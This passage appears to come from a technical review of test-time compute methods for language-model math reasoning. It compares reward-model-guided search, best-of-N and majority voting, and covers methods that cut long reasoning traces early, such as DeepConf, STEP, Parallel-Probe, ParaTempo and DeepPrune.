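DORA and ETS both ran on models that write short solutions in separate steps, but reasoning models also repeat work across parallel attempts. *Share More, Search Less* (2026) sampled 64 solutions in parallel from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 on problems from the 2024 and 2025 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT). As the attempts grew longer, each new stretch of text repeated more of what other attempts had already found. The paper's method collects the attempts' findings at fixed intervals and adds them to the context of every attempt, so the model can build on a result instead of deriving it again.

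Several of DORA's developers have also moved to sharing findings between attempts. In *Do Not Waste Your Rollouts* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), the model makes its attempts in batches. After each batch, it extracts useful intermediate results and dead ends from every attempt, removes entries too similar to those already stored, and puts the rest in the prompt for the next batch. On HMMT 2025, the average accuracy of a single attempt by the same Qwen3 model rose from 69.0% in the first batch to 83.9% after three more batches. A majority vote over 128 independent attempts reached 74.8%. The method needs no PRM, and accuracy improves because the model writes more correct solutions.

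When the method removes duplicates, it stores each lemma once, whether twenty attempts derived it independently or only one did. This keeps common but trivial steps from filling the prompt. It also discards information about how many attempts agreed on a lemma, which could have helped the model tell a sound lemma from an isolated mistake.

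## When reward-guided search falls behind plain sampling

Best-of-N and weighted voting use a PRM's scores once, when the solutions are complete. Beam search, REBASE and DORA use them after every step, and a candidate that receives no rollouts is permanently dropped. A PRM can therefore be reliable enough to choose among finished solutions but too unreliable to guide a search.

### How pruning errors compound

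Suppose a search holds one correct partial solution, and in every round there is a 5% chance that the PRM ranks it too low to survive. It lasts 10 rounds with probability $0.95^{10}$, or 60%, and 30 rounds with probability $0.95^{30}$, or 21%. If $\delta_t$ is the chance of wrongful pruning in round $t$, the chance of surviving $T$ rounds is

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-\delta_t)$$

A 90% chance of surviving 30 rounds requires an error rate of only 0.35% per round.

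The tolerable error rate is roughly inversely proportional to the number of rounds. *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (2026) derives the same relation for logic and graph-colouring solvers that use a learned model to decide when to turn back. Such a solver takes some extra steps if it continues down a branch with no solution, but it can lose the solution for good if it abandons the branch that holds it.

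*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) proves a version of this result for beam search, assuming each score is the true value plus a bias and random noise. A search that keeps one candidate can lose the correct solution to a single overrated wrong one, while a search that keeps $w$ candidates loses it only if at least $w$ wrong ones outrank every correct one. A wider beam lowers the risk in each round, but the risk still accumulates over the rounds. Widening the beam also helps less when the wrong candidates are copies of one partial solution, because they share its error and probably its inflated score.

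### Errors that more samples don't fix

Repeating the search helps if the PRM's errors are random. If each run has a 21% chance of success, ten independent runs find a correct solution 91% of the time. But if the PRM always underrates the correct approach on 79% of problems and always ranks it well on the rest, ten runs solve only the same 21% of problems as one run. Plain sampling avoids this limit because it doesn't use PRM scores to drop partial solutions. If the policy model solves a problem on 5% of its attempts, 64 attempts include a correct solution 96% of the time.

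More candidates per round may not help either. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, consider $n$ candidates of which exactly one is correct. Its true quality exceeds that of the others by $\Delta$, and the scores contain normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best of the wrong scores tends to rise with the number of candidates, and it overtakes the correct candidate's average score at about

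$$\hat n = 1+\exp\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

This gives 8 candidates for $\Delta = 2\sigma$ and 91 for $\Delta = 3\sigma$, so a modest improvement in the scorer allows a much larger pool.

The limit depends heavily on the assumption that a larger pool still contains only one correct candidate. If instead one candidate in ten is correct at any pool size, and $\Delta = \sigma$, the top scorer is correct 34% of the time with 16 candidates and 60% with 256, even though $\hat n$ is below 3. Random noise of this kind makes selection imperfect but doesn't make a larger pool harmful. When accuracy falls as the pool grows, the more likely cause is a type of wrong step that the PRM rates above the correct ones.

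### An early lead that disappears

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, measured how this affects coverage. They trained Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B to write solutions and tested two kinds of scorer. One was an outcome value model (OVM), which estimates the chance that a partial solution will reach the correct answer and learns only from the final answers of complete solutions. The other was a PRM trained on the Math-Shepherd step labels. The search kept $b$ partial solutions per round and wrote eight continuations of each. They compared this search with $b$ independent attempts.

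On GSM8K, the grade-school problems, PRM-guided search led by more than 20 points when each method returned one solution. Repeated sampling had overtaken it by the time each returned 16 solutions, and was about 5 points ahead at 32. On MATH, OVM-guided search lost its lead at only four solutions. The table shows search's coverage minus repeated sampling's, in percentage points, for DeepSeekMath.

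| Problems | OVM, 1 solution | OVM, 32 solutions | PRM, 1 solution | PRM, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, absent from training | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
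| Level 5, absent from training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

Search's early lead over plain sampling is largest on problems of moderate difficulty, and its later deficit is generally larger on harder ones. Leaving a difficulty level out of the training data increases the deficit, clearly with the OVM but by only 1.3 points with the PRM on level 5. Yu and colleagues suspect that noisy and missing labels in the Math-Shepherd data contributed to the PRM's weaker results.

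Counting only finished solutions understates how much compute the search uses. To return one solution, it writes eight candidates at every step, so it generates roughly eight times as much text as a single plain attempt, and the scorer must also read that text. At equal compute, the search's early lead would be smaller. Its later loss is also more striking, because it fell behind 32 plain attempts while generating several times as much text.

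To find the cause, Yu and colleagues looked at OVM-guided searches that kept 8 of 64 candidates per round. They completed each MATH candidate 16 times and called it viable if any completion reached the right answer. In 77% to 80% of the failed MATH searches, the policy model generated at least one viable candidate, but the scorer discarded every one. In the rest, the model generated none. The researchers also varied the number of candidates in the first round, up to 256. Larger pools contained a viable candidate more often, but the chance that the scorer kept one rose only slightly, levelled off or fell.

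Lower coverage doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy after voting. Search can miss a correct solution that would have appeared once in 32 attempts on one problem, while making the correct answer to another problem common enough to win the vote. Snell and colleagues compared accuracy after weighted voting and found that beam search stayed ahead on problems of medium difficulty. Coverage matters most when a reliable checker can pick out a single correct solution, as with formal proofs.

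### Best-of-8 against tree search

Cinquin and colleagues compared final answers on 23 problem sets, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and the seven-billion-parameter PRM made for it. They ran the greedy search described earlier, beam search, Monte Carlo tree search, best-first search (which always continues the highest-scoring unfinished solution anywhere in the tree) and an adaptive method of their own. Their method keeps sampling next steps until the expected improvement in the best score no longer justifies another sample.

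| Method | Average accuracy | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote over 8 solutions | 71.4% | 82 million |
| Best-of-8 | 72.7% | 82 million |
| Greedy search, 6 candidates per step | 71.6% | 56 million |
| Adaptive sampling, cheaper version | 70.5% | 90 million |
| Beam search, 4 survivors | 71.9% | 210 million |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% | 894 million |
| Best-first search | 46.0% | 652 million |

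No search method beat best-of-8 on average, and beam search generated two and a half times as many tokens. The scores for beam search and Monte Carlo tree search were not statistically significantly different from the best-of-8 score. Greedy search, however, used about a third fewer tokens than best-of-8 and scored only 1.1 points lower. Best-first search finished a solution only 53% of the time, probably because it kept returning to short partial solutions with high scores.

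One set of science and mathematics questions lowers the average for Monte Carlo tree search, which scored 31.7% on it, while best-of-8 scored 74.0%. Without that set, the average for Monte Carlo tree search would be 73.0%, slightly above the 72.6% for best-of-8, but it used eleven times as many tokens. On the 60 questions of the 2024 and 2025 AIME, best-of-8 solved 9, the beam search in the table solved 14, and Monte Carlo tree search solved 15. The eight plain attempts included a correct solution for only 13 of these hard questions, so the searches may have found solutions that plain sampling missed. This is weak evidence, because the difference is only a few questions and the searches generated much more text.

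Across all 23 sets, eight plain attempts had a coverage of 79.8%, so perfect selection would add seven points to best-of-8, far more than any search did. The same PRM has to guide the search and select among finished solutions, and its scores are less informative in the middle of a solution than at the end. The correlation between score and correctness was also higher on GSM8K and MATH, the source of the PRM's training problems, than on the other sets. About thirty steps from the end, the correlation was similarly low for both groups.

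### Beams scored by likelihood

*The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) is often cited as evidence against search in general. The paper tests eight open models, the smallest with 32 billion parameters, on AIME and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Wider beams never improved accuracy. For the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, accuracy dropped sharply once the beam was wider than 2, and for GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-32B it stayed flat or declined.

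All seven models with results for beam search of width 8 solved fewer of the 60 AIME questions with it than with a majority vote over eight attempts. GPT-OSS-120B solved 43 with the beam and 49 with the vote, DeepSeek-R1 41 and 49, and Qwen3-235B-Instruct 18 and 39. The two methods often used similar amounts of compute. GPT-OSS-120B, for instance, averaged 34,800 tokens per question with the beam and 32,000 with the vote.

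However, these beams kept the partial solutions to which the policy model assigned the highest probability. Agarwal and colleagues ran the models through a commercial API and used only methods that work through one, so they didn't use a PRM. Their results show that likelihood is a poor guide for long reasoning, but they didn't test PRM-guided search.

Dalal and colleagues show how much the scorer matters by running the same beam search with two scorers, likelihood and the Math-Shepherd PRM. They used 5,975 questions in ten subjects, including mathematics, science and medicine. The search kept four partial solutions and generated four continuations of each.

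| Policy model | Likelihood: one attempt | Likelihood: beam search | PRM: one attempt | PRM: beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 71.3% | 71.4% | 71.7% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 59.7% | 54.3% | 59.2% | 65.4% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 42.4% | 38.5% | 42.3% | 51.2% |

Beam search improved accuracy for all three models when a process reward model (PRM) scored the candidates, but it either didn't help or lowered accuracy when they were scored by likelihood. However, the experiment compared beam search, which used 16 candidates per step, with a single attempt, which takes far less compute. It did not include a vote over 16 complete solutions.

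*Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared majority voting with best-of-N, repeated revision, mixtures of several answers and other methods on mathematics, science and programming. Majority voting was the strongest simple method for both reasoning and ordinary models, although more elaborate methods occasionally beat it on ordinary ones such as Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The study deliberately left out trained scorers and had the policy model judge its own answers, so it also provides little evidence about search with a good PRM.

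### Better scores and softer pruning

Most of these results could be blamed on the PRM rather than on search itself. Liu et al. and Gan et al. held the policy model fixed, replaced only the PRM, and found that better PRMs changed the outcome. Search also tends to do best with small budgets and on problems of medium difficulty, and several of the failures above come from large budgets or very hard problems. The remaining proposals keep the PRM but make the search depend on it less.

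The simplest change is to draw the survivors at random, as particle filtering does. Yu and colleagues tested this on selection rounds they had already recorded, giving each candidate a weight of $e^{v/T}$, where $v$ is its score. On MATH, the share of rounds in which at least one viable candidate survived was 2.8 points higher at $T = 0.1$, and 6.1 points higher at $T = 10$, than when the eight highest-scoring candidates were kept. If scores run from 0 to 1, no weight at $T = 10$ is more than 11% above another, so the draw is nearly uniform. However, they didn't run complete searches this way, and nearly uniform pruning would also discard most of the scorer's information about which candidates are better.

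Joo and Klabjan instead penalise sets of similar candidates, on the assumption that the PRM makes similar errors on similar text. From a pool with scores $s_i$, their search keeps the set of $m$ candidates with the highest

$$\sum_i s_i - B\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}}$$

where the sums run over the set, $K_{ij}$ is 1 for identical candidates and near 0 for very different ones, and $B$ reflects how large the PRM's errors may be. In the running example, suppose A and B are near copies with scores of 0.9 and 0.8, and C is unrelated with 0.6. Keeping A and B is worth $1.7 - 2B$, and keeping A and C is worth $1.5 - 1.41B$, so the search prefers the second pair once $B$ exceeds about 0.34. DORA also favours uncrowded candidates, but it does so by changing the number of rollouts each one gets.

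The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 with a 1.5-billion-parameter PRM.

| Policy model | Budget | Best-of-N | Beam search | With similarity penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 16 | 75.2% | 72.4% | 76.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 64 | 76.8% | 76.6% | 78.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 16 | 63.4% | 63.2% | 63.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 64 | 65.8% | 66.4% | 70.2% |

Ordinary beam search gains little or nothing over best-of-N here, while beam search with the penalty beats best-of-N by 0.4 to 4.4 points. Joo and Klabjan report an average relative improvement of 17% to 35% over beam search, but the AIME results inflate this average. Going from 8.9% to 16.7% on AIME 2024 counts as an 88% improvement but amounts to two or three questions.

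Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, remove the competition between partial solutions altogether. The policy model proposes a next step, and the search accepts it with probability

$$w = (V\,Q)^{\alpha}$$

Here $V$ is a PRM's estimate of whether the step is correct, $Q$ is another model's estimate of whether the solution will go on to reach the right answer, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the scores count. After a rejection, the policy model proposes another step. If the search rejects five steps in a row, it picks one of them at random with weights $w/(1-w)$. It builds each solution separately in this way, then takes a majority vote.

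Suppose that at a decisive step the policy model proposes a correct step and a wrong one equally often, but the scorers give the correct step $w = 0.2$ and the wrong one 0.8. A search that keeps only the top-scoring step drops the correct one whenever both appear. Random acceptance takes the correct step about 20% of the time, so at least one of 16 solutions takes it with 97% probability. Coverage therefore stays high, but the vote may still be wrong because about 13 of the 16 solutions take the wrong step. Raising $\alpha$ from 1 to 5 cuts the 20% to about 3%, which brings back much of the original problem of losing the correct step.

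On five benchmarks, two of them mathematical, the method was more accurate on average than beam search, weighted voting and the other baselines. The policy models had only 1.5 to 4 billion parameters. The method ran out of proposals in about 46% of steps at $\alpha = 1$, although Fadeeva and colleagues describe this as relatively infrequent. In those steps, the policy model generated five continuations, and only one was kept.

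### What a check costs

Search has to beat whatever the same compute would buy in plain samples. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, worked this out for generative verifiers, which write a chain of thought about a complete solution before giving a verdict. If one check takes $\lambda$ times as many tokens as a solution, then $S$ solutions with $V$ checks each cost as much as

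$$S(1+\lambda V)$$

unchecked solutions. With $\lambda = 2$ and 32 checks, one checked solution costs as much as 65 unchecked ones. At an equal number of solutions, checking looked clearly better than voting, and it matched the vote with a quarter as many. At equal compute, voting won until the budget was large.

| Model and test | Compute to match the best vote | Gain over voting at a larger budget |
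|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 8 times | 3.8% at 128 times |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, MATH | 64 times | 5.4% at 512 times |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH | 4 times | 1.7% at 64 times |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 4 times | 2.5% at 16 times |

The first two models had extra training as verifiers, while the other two were only prompted to verify. A trained Llama-3.1-8B verifier reached the same accuracy as an untrained one with up to 16 times less compute. Checking helped more on hard problems. On AIME 2024, with Llama-3.1-8B, checking nearly doubled the accuracy of voting but used 256 times the compute.

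Voting stops improving at around 128 solutions, so beyond that point compute is better used to check solutions. Checking helps at large compute budgets, where Yu and colleagues saw search lose its advantage. If a verifier misjudges a finished solution, all the others remain available, but a scorer that misjudges a partial solution during a search can also remove every solution that would have followed from it. Singhi and colleagues found that the best number of solutions grows as $C^{0.57}$ with compute $C$, and the best number of checks per solution as $C^{0.39}$. With ten times the compute, it is therefore best to generate about 3.7 times as many solutions and check each one about 2.5 times as often.

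A PRM scores a solution without generating text, so it uses much less compute than a generative verifier of the same size. Even so, when a seven-billion-parameter PRM guides a one-billion-parameter policy model, the fair comparison is a majority vote over about eight times as many solutions sampled without guidance.

### Reasoning models

Most of these experiments steer models that write short solutions, and few studies have directly tested PRM-guided search on reasoning models. *Hidden States as Early Signals* (2026) used a PRM only for selection, weighting votes among 64 traces per question from Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. Accuracy rose from 86.7% to 87.5% on AIME 2025 and from 65.0% to 67.5% on the 2025 HMMT. With four runs of 30 questions on each benchmark, these gains amount to one and three more correct answers out of 120. The PRM also has more parameters than the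 model that wrote the traces.

Pruning errors also compound over more steps in long traces. A trace of 20,000 tokens contains about 78 steps of 256 tokens, so with a 5% chance of wrongful pruning per step, a correct trace would survive only 2% of the time. The scores may also be less reliable. Reasoning models often go back and correct themselves, so an error halfway through a trace is weaker evidence that the final answer is wrong than it would be in a short solution.

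Larger steps reduce the number of rounds. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) uses blocks of 2,048 tokens and at most four rounds of pruning, guided by ThinkPRM, a PRM that writes out its own reasoning. ThinkPRM's developers had searched up to 20 levels deep, with a new step at every blank line. At the same 5% error rate, a correct trace would have an 81% chance of surviving four rounds, but the stated reason for the change is to save compute, since the search has to compete with methods that check complete solutions. After each round, the procedure keeps a fixed fraction of the traces and makes no copies of them, so it is effectively a rule for stopping weak traces early.

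## Cutting long reasoning traces before they finish

A reasoning model's chain of thought, or trace, can run to tens of thousands of tokens. On one AIME 2025 question, correct traces from Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 averaged 35,300 tokens and incorrect ones 42,500, according to *Hidden States as Early Signals*. Such traces don't divide neatly into steps that a PRM can score, and the model may correct an early error thousands of tokens later.

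Most allocation methods for these models therefore start N traces at once instead of building a tree of scored steps. They track each trace with a signal that takes little compute and use it to decide which traces continue. DeepConf and STEP also use their signal to choose the final answer, and they can beat a majority vote over all N complete traces. Parallel-Probe, ParaTempo and DeepPrune mainly try to match that vote with less compute.

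### How much the opening reveals

Cutting traces early works only if the start of a trace helps predict whether its final answer will be correct. Bi, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cut Your Losses! Learning to Prune Paths Early for Efficient Parallel Reasoning* that it does, because models struggle to recover from a flawed start. They started 64 traces per problem, paused them at 2,048 tokens and finished only the 8 with the highest scores. The table shows the average accuracy of the finished traces on AIME 2025.

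| Signal used to choose 8 of 64 | DeepSeek-distilled Qwen3, 8B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| None (all 64 finish) | 70.7% | 71.0% |
| Similarity between texts | 69.2% | 69.2% |
| Separate judge model | 72.5% | 69.2% |
| Token confidence | 70.4% | 70.8% |
| STOP | 72.9% | 75.4% |

Choosing traces at random would give the first row on average, and most of the signals did no better. STOP, the paper's own method, is a small trained add-on that reads the model's stored internal state. Its training label for an opening is the fraction of 32 sampled continuations that reach the right answer, the same kind of label that many PRMs learn from. The traces it kept were only two to four points more accurate than the average trace, partly because choosing among traces can't help on problems that the model always or never solves.

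A small advantage can still improve results. With GPT-OSS-20B and a fixed token budget, STOP raised voting accuracy on AIME 2025 from 84% to nearly 90%. In AIMO3, a competition that allowed one GPU and five hours for 50 problems, GPT-OSS-120B scored 39 without cutting and 43 when it started 16 traces and finished 8.

*Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey and audit, describes cases in which cutting a trace early forces a wrong answer that the full trace would have corrected.

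### Token confidence

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, introduced DeepConf, which needs no second model and no training. It measures how sure the model is of each token by

$$C_i = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log P_i(j)$$

where $P_i(j)$ is the probability of the $j$-th most likely token at position $i$. The sign looks backwards at first. But when the model is sure, one token takes nearly all the probability and the runners-up get almost none, so their logarithms are large and negative. With $k = 2$, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give a confidence of 2.31, and an even split gives 0.69.

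Single tokens are noisy, so DeepConf averages $C_i$ over a sliding window $G$ of 2,048 tokens:

$$C_G = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i\in G} C_i$$

It then works as follows.

1. The model writes 16 complete traces, and DeepConf records the lowest window confidence in each.
2. DeepConf sets a threshold that the top 10% of these traces pass (the "low" version) or the top 90% (the "high" version).
3. The model starts more traces, and DeepConf stops each one as soon as its window confidence falls below the threshold.
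4. The remaining traces go to a weighted vote, with each trace's lowest window confidence as its weight.

DeepConf also saves compute by launching no more traces once one answer holds 95% of the weight. The table compares the low version with majority voting over 512 traces. "DeepSeek-8B" is an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

| Model and test | Majority vote | DeepConf-low | Tokens saved by cutting traces | Tokens saved in total |
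|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2024 | 86.7% | 92.5% | 57% | 78% |
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 82.3% | 86.4% | 54% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 69.8% | 77.6% | 57% | 64% |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2024 | 84.8% | 89.5% | 30% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2025 | 80.1% | 80.2% | 31% | 53% |
| Qwen3-32B, HMMT 2025 | 63.4% | 64.5% | 31% | 44% |

DeepConf selects among the kinds of solution the model already produces, so its higher accuracy comes from filtering out low-confidence traces. With 512 complete traces, averaged over 23 pairs of model and test, majority voting scored 83.0%, as did weighting every vote by its trace's lowest window confidence. Keeping only the most confident tenth of traces before the vote scored 84.4%. The lack of gain from weighting fits Althoubi's finding that confidence weights hardly ever change the winning answer.

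The filter's effect on any particular test is hard to predict. Keeping the top tenth raised accuracy in 12 of 20 pairs, by up to 9.4 points, and lowered it in the other 8, by up to 4.7. Fu and colleagues attribute the losses to problems on which the model is confidently wrong. The high version is safer but saves fewer tokens, between 19% and 59% on the mathematics tests.

Confidence is also least useful early in a trace, when cutting would save the most tokens. Filtering by confidence in the first tenth of each trace gave 81.9% accuracy, below plain voting, while filtering by the last tenth gave 84.6%. The paper's best-known result, 99.9% on AIME 2025 with GPT-OSS-120B, used confidence in the last 2,048 tokens of complete traces, so it saved no tokens. The version that cuts traces scored 97.9% with 85% fewer tokens, compared with 97.1% for plain voting.

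### Hidden states

*Hidden States as Early Signals* introduces STEP, a method that uses the model's hidden state, the list of numbers the model computes internally at each token. At every blank line in a trace, a two-layer network turns the hidden state into an estimated probability that the trace is correct. The trace's score is the average of these estimates so far. The network was trained on 5,000 correct and 5,000 incorrect traces from older HMMT problems. Each step was given the label of its whole trace, so sound steps in incorrect traces were labeled incorrect.

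STEP cuts a trace only when the GPU runs out of memory, and it removes the one with the lowest score. At the end, it weights each remaining trace's vote by its score. The table shows results with 64 traces, averaged over HMMT 2024 and 2025.

| Model | Method | Accuracy | Tokens per problem | Time per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Majority vote | 57.9% | 1.81 million | 2,055 s |
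| | DeepConf-low | 62.5% | 1.05 million | 1,313 s |
| | STEP | 64.2% | 1.13 million | 856 s |
| DeepSeek-8B | Majority vote | 62.9% | 2.01 million | 2,891 s |
| | DeepConf-low | 64.2% | 1.04 million | 1,666 s |
| | STEP | 66.3% | 1.10 million | 1,061 s |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | Majority vote | 65.9% | 1.37 million | 2,467 s |
| | DeepConf-low | 66.3% | 0.74 million | 1,647 s |
| | STEP | 67.1% | 0.58 million | 637 s |

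STEP's higher accuracy comes from its weighted vote, not from cutting traces. On HMMT 2025 with Qwen3-4B, a majority vote scored 65.0%, STEP's weighted vote over all 64 complete traces scored 71.7%, and STEP with cutting scored 70.0%. With DeepSeek-8B, the scores were 70.0%, 75.8% and 73.3%, respectively. Cutting lost two or three correct answers out of 120 but made the wait much shorter.

The number of traces STEP cuts depends on GPU memory, which is unusual for an allocation rule. STEP would cut fewer traces on a GPU with more memory, and none on a GPU with enough. In a test with 32 traces, accuracy varied between 68.3% and 73.3% as the memory limit rose from 50% to 90% of a 96-gigabyte GPU, with no steady trend.

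### Agreement between traces

A model may reach an answer long before its reasoning trace ends. *Parallel-Probe* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) pauses each trace every 500 tokens, inserts the marker that ends the model's thinking to get an answer, and then resumes the trace from where it paused. Let $d_t$ be the most common answer at probe $t$. All traces stop once $d_t$ has stayed the same for $u$ probes in a row. Before that, the method drops any trace whose answer has differed from the most common one at each of the last $k$ probes. Neither rule applies during a warm-up. In the sensitivity tests, the warm-up lasted 12 or 15 probes and $k$ was between 8 and 12.

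The saving is possible because most of the later tokens don't change the result. Across 360 model-question pairs, the leading answer settled on average after 31% of the length of the longest trace. The next table compares the method with a majority vote over 64 traces, with results averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025.

| Model | Majority vote | Parallel-Probe | Total tokens saved | Longest trace shortened by |
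|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 22.8% | 23.3% | 22% | 36% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 47.0% | 45.1% | 26% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.8% | 66.8% | 25% | 33% |
| Qwen3-8B | 68.6% | 68.5% | 25% | 32% |

Accuracy stays about the same for every model except the 1.7-billion-parameter one. Comparing traces matters, because a rule that stops each trace when its own answer settles, regardless of the others, lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy to 63.2%. Removing the warm-up lowered the smallest model's accuracy on the two AIME sets from 25.8% to 23.5%.

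Zheng and colleagues simulated this process on 128 stored traces per question, so they measured tokens rather than running time. Forced answers are also an imperfect probe because, as *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* warns, an end-of-thinking marker in an unusual place may not end the reasoning cleanly.

### Losing the only correct trace

Suppose eight traces work on a counting problem whose answer is 72. After 7,500 tokens, five give 60 because they missed a case, two give 45, and one has found that case and gives 72. Each has kept its answer for eight probes, so a rule with $k = 8$ drops the three traces whose answer isn't 60, including the only correct one.

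If no trace would have changed its answer, the vote returns 60 with or without the cut, so voting accuracy stays the same. But the cut reduces coverage from one to zero, so a judge or PRM that would have recognised the correct solution can no longer choose it.

The cut can also change the result of the vote. Suppose both traces at 45 and two of those at 60 would find the missing case and switch to 72 if they were allowed to finish. The full vote would be five for 72 and three for 60. If the three traces that disagree with 60 are cut, only two of the remaining five switch, and 60 wins three to two. If the stopping rule has already fired, those two don't switch either.

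### Confidence over time

ParaTempo, from Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *ParaTempo*, also asks for an answer every 500 tokens, but it judges each trace by its own recent history. At each probe it records the probabilities of up to 20 candidate answers. If $g$ is the average of the last seven of these distributions, the trace's *temporal confidence* is

$$C = e^{-H(g)}, \qquad H(g) = -\sum_v g(v)\log g(v)$$

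Temporal confidence equals 1 if every probe puts all its probability on the same answer, and 1/2 if the average is split evenly between two answers. If a trace puts all its probability on 60 at one probe and on 72 at the next, its confidence is full at each probe, but its temporal confidence is about 0.5.

After a warm-up of 15 probes, four rules apply:

- ParaTempo drops a trace whose temporal confidence is below the median of the warm-up values.
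- It retires a trace whose leading answer has held at least 90% of the averaged probability for nine probes in a row. The trace stops, but its answer still counts.
- It fills a dropped trace's place with a copy of the most confident eligible trace, which continues with different random choices.
- It ends the whole run when the leading answer's total weight reaches half the number of traces in the vote.

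The tests used 16 traces of at most 16,384 tokens.

| Model and test | Majority vote | ParaTempo | Tokens saved | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, AIME 2026 | 87.5% | 83.3% | 30% | 21% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, HMMT November 2025 | 69.2% | 73.3% | 30% | 20% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, HMMT February 2026 | 45.5% | 42.4% | 29% | 18% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, AIME 2026 | 90.0% | 86.7% | 19% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, HMMT November 2025 | 68.3% | 63.3% | 16% | 20% |
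| GPT-OSS-20B, HMMT February 2026 | 56.8% | 51.5% | 20% | 26% |

The accuracy is lower than the vote's in five of the six rows, though Zhang and colleagues call it competitive. This may be partly because they chose the signal for its ability to predict whether a trace's answer will stay the same over the next few probes, and a wrong answer can be as stable as a right one.

Their re-tests of two older methods are more worrying, because both scored below the vote. Averaged over the three mathematics tests, Parallel-Probe scored 61.4% with Qwen3.5, against 67.4% for the vote, and 63.1% against 71.7% with GPT-OSS-20B. DeepConf-low scored 50.0% and 56.4%, below even a single attempt (59.6% and 57.4%). The number of traces probably explains much of DeepConf-low's low scores, since the top tenth of 16 traces is only one or two votes, compared with about 51 for 512 traces.

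The length limit also matters. The Qwen3.5 traces in the full vote averaged over 14,000 tokens, so many must have reached the limit. *Recursive Agentic Reasoning* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, limited to 16,000 tokens, ran out before giving any answer on 36.1% of Omni-MATH problems. A method that probes for answers can still count such a trace, but an ordinary vote can count it only by forcing an answer at the end, so results under a tight limit may not carry over to a loose one.

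### Redundant traces

Tu, Li and colleagues (2025) observed in *DeepPrune* that over 80% of pairs of traces for the same problem end in the same answer, so they trained a four-billion-parameter judge to predict from the openings of two traces whether their answers will match. Embedding similarity takes less compute but was barely better than guessing. On the first 700 tokens, it ranked a matching pair above a non-matching one 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For the trained judge, the figure is 87% in the paper's results table and 71% in its abstract. The weak embedding result suggests that DORA's method of grouping short solutions by their embeddings would not transfer easily to long traces.

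DeepPrune groups the 512 traces by these predictions, finishes up to 20 from the largest group, and chooses an answer by a vote among them. If every trace lands in a separate group, it treats this as a failure of the judge and finishes 32 random traces instead. The last column below, calculated from the published token counts, shows how many complete traces per problem the same number of tokens would have produced.

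| Model and test | Vote over 512 | DeepPrune | Tokens saved | Equivalent complete traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2024 | 86.7% | 86.7% | 88% | 59 |
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 83.3% | 83.3% | 92% | 43 |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2024 | 86.7% | 90.0% | 86% | 69 |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2025 | 80.0% | 90.0% | 91% | 45 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, AIME 2024 | 93.3% | 90.0% | 80% | 105 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, AIME 2025 | 90.0% | 93.3% | 82% | 93 |

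These savings are the largest of any method here, but they are measured against a large baseline of 512 traces. Bay and Yearick found that a vote usually settles within a few dozen attempts, so a plain vote over 43 to 105 traces might do about as well without a judge. Tu and colleagues didn't make that comparison. The ten-point gain for Qwen3-32B is three questions out of 30.

The method is also meant to preserve different answers, yet it takes its final answer from the largest group. When the researchers instead kept one trace from each group, the results depended heavily on the threshold for merging traces based on the judge's predictions. Lowering that threshold from 0.63 to 0.5 cut coverage from 96.7% to 70% for Qwen3-32B on AIME 2025.

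### Why saved tokens are not saved time

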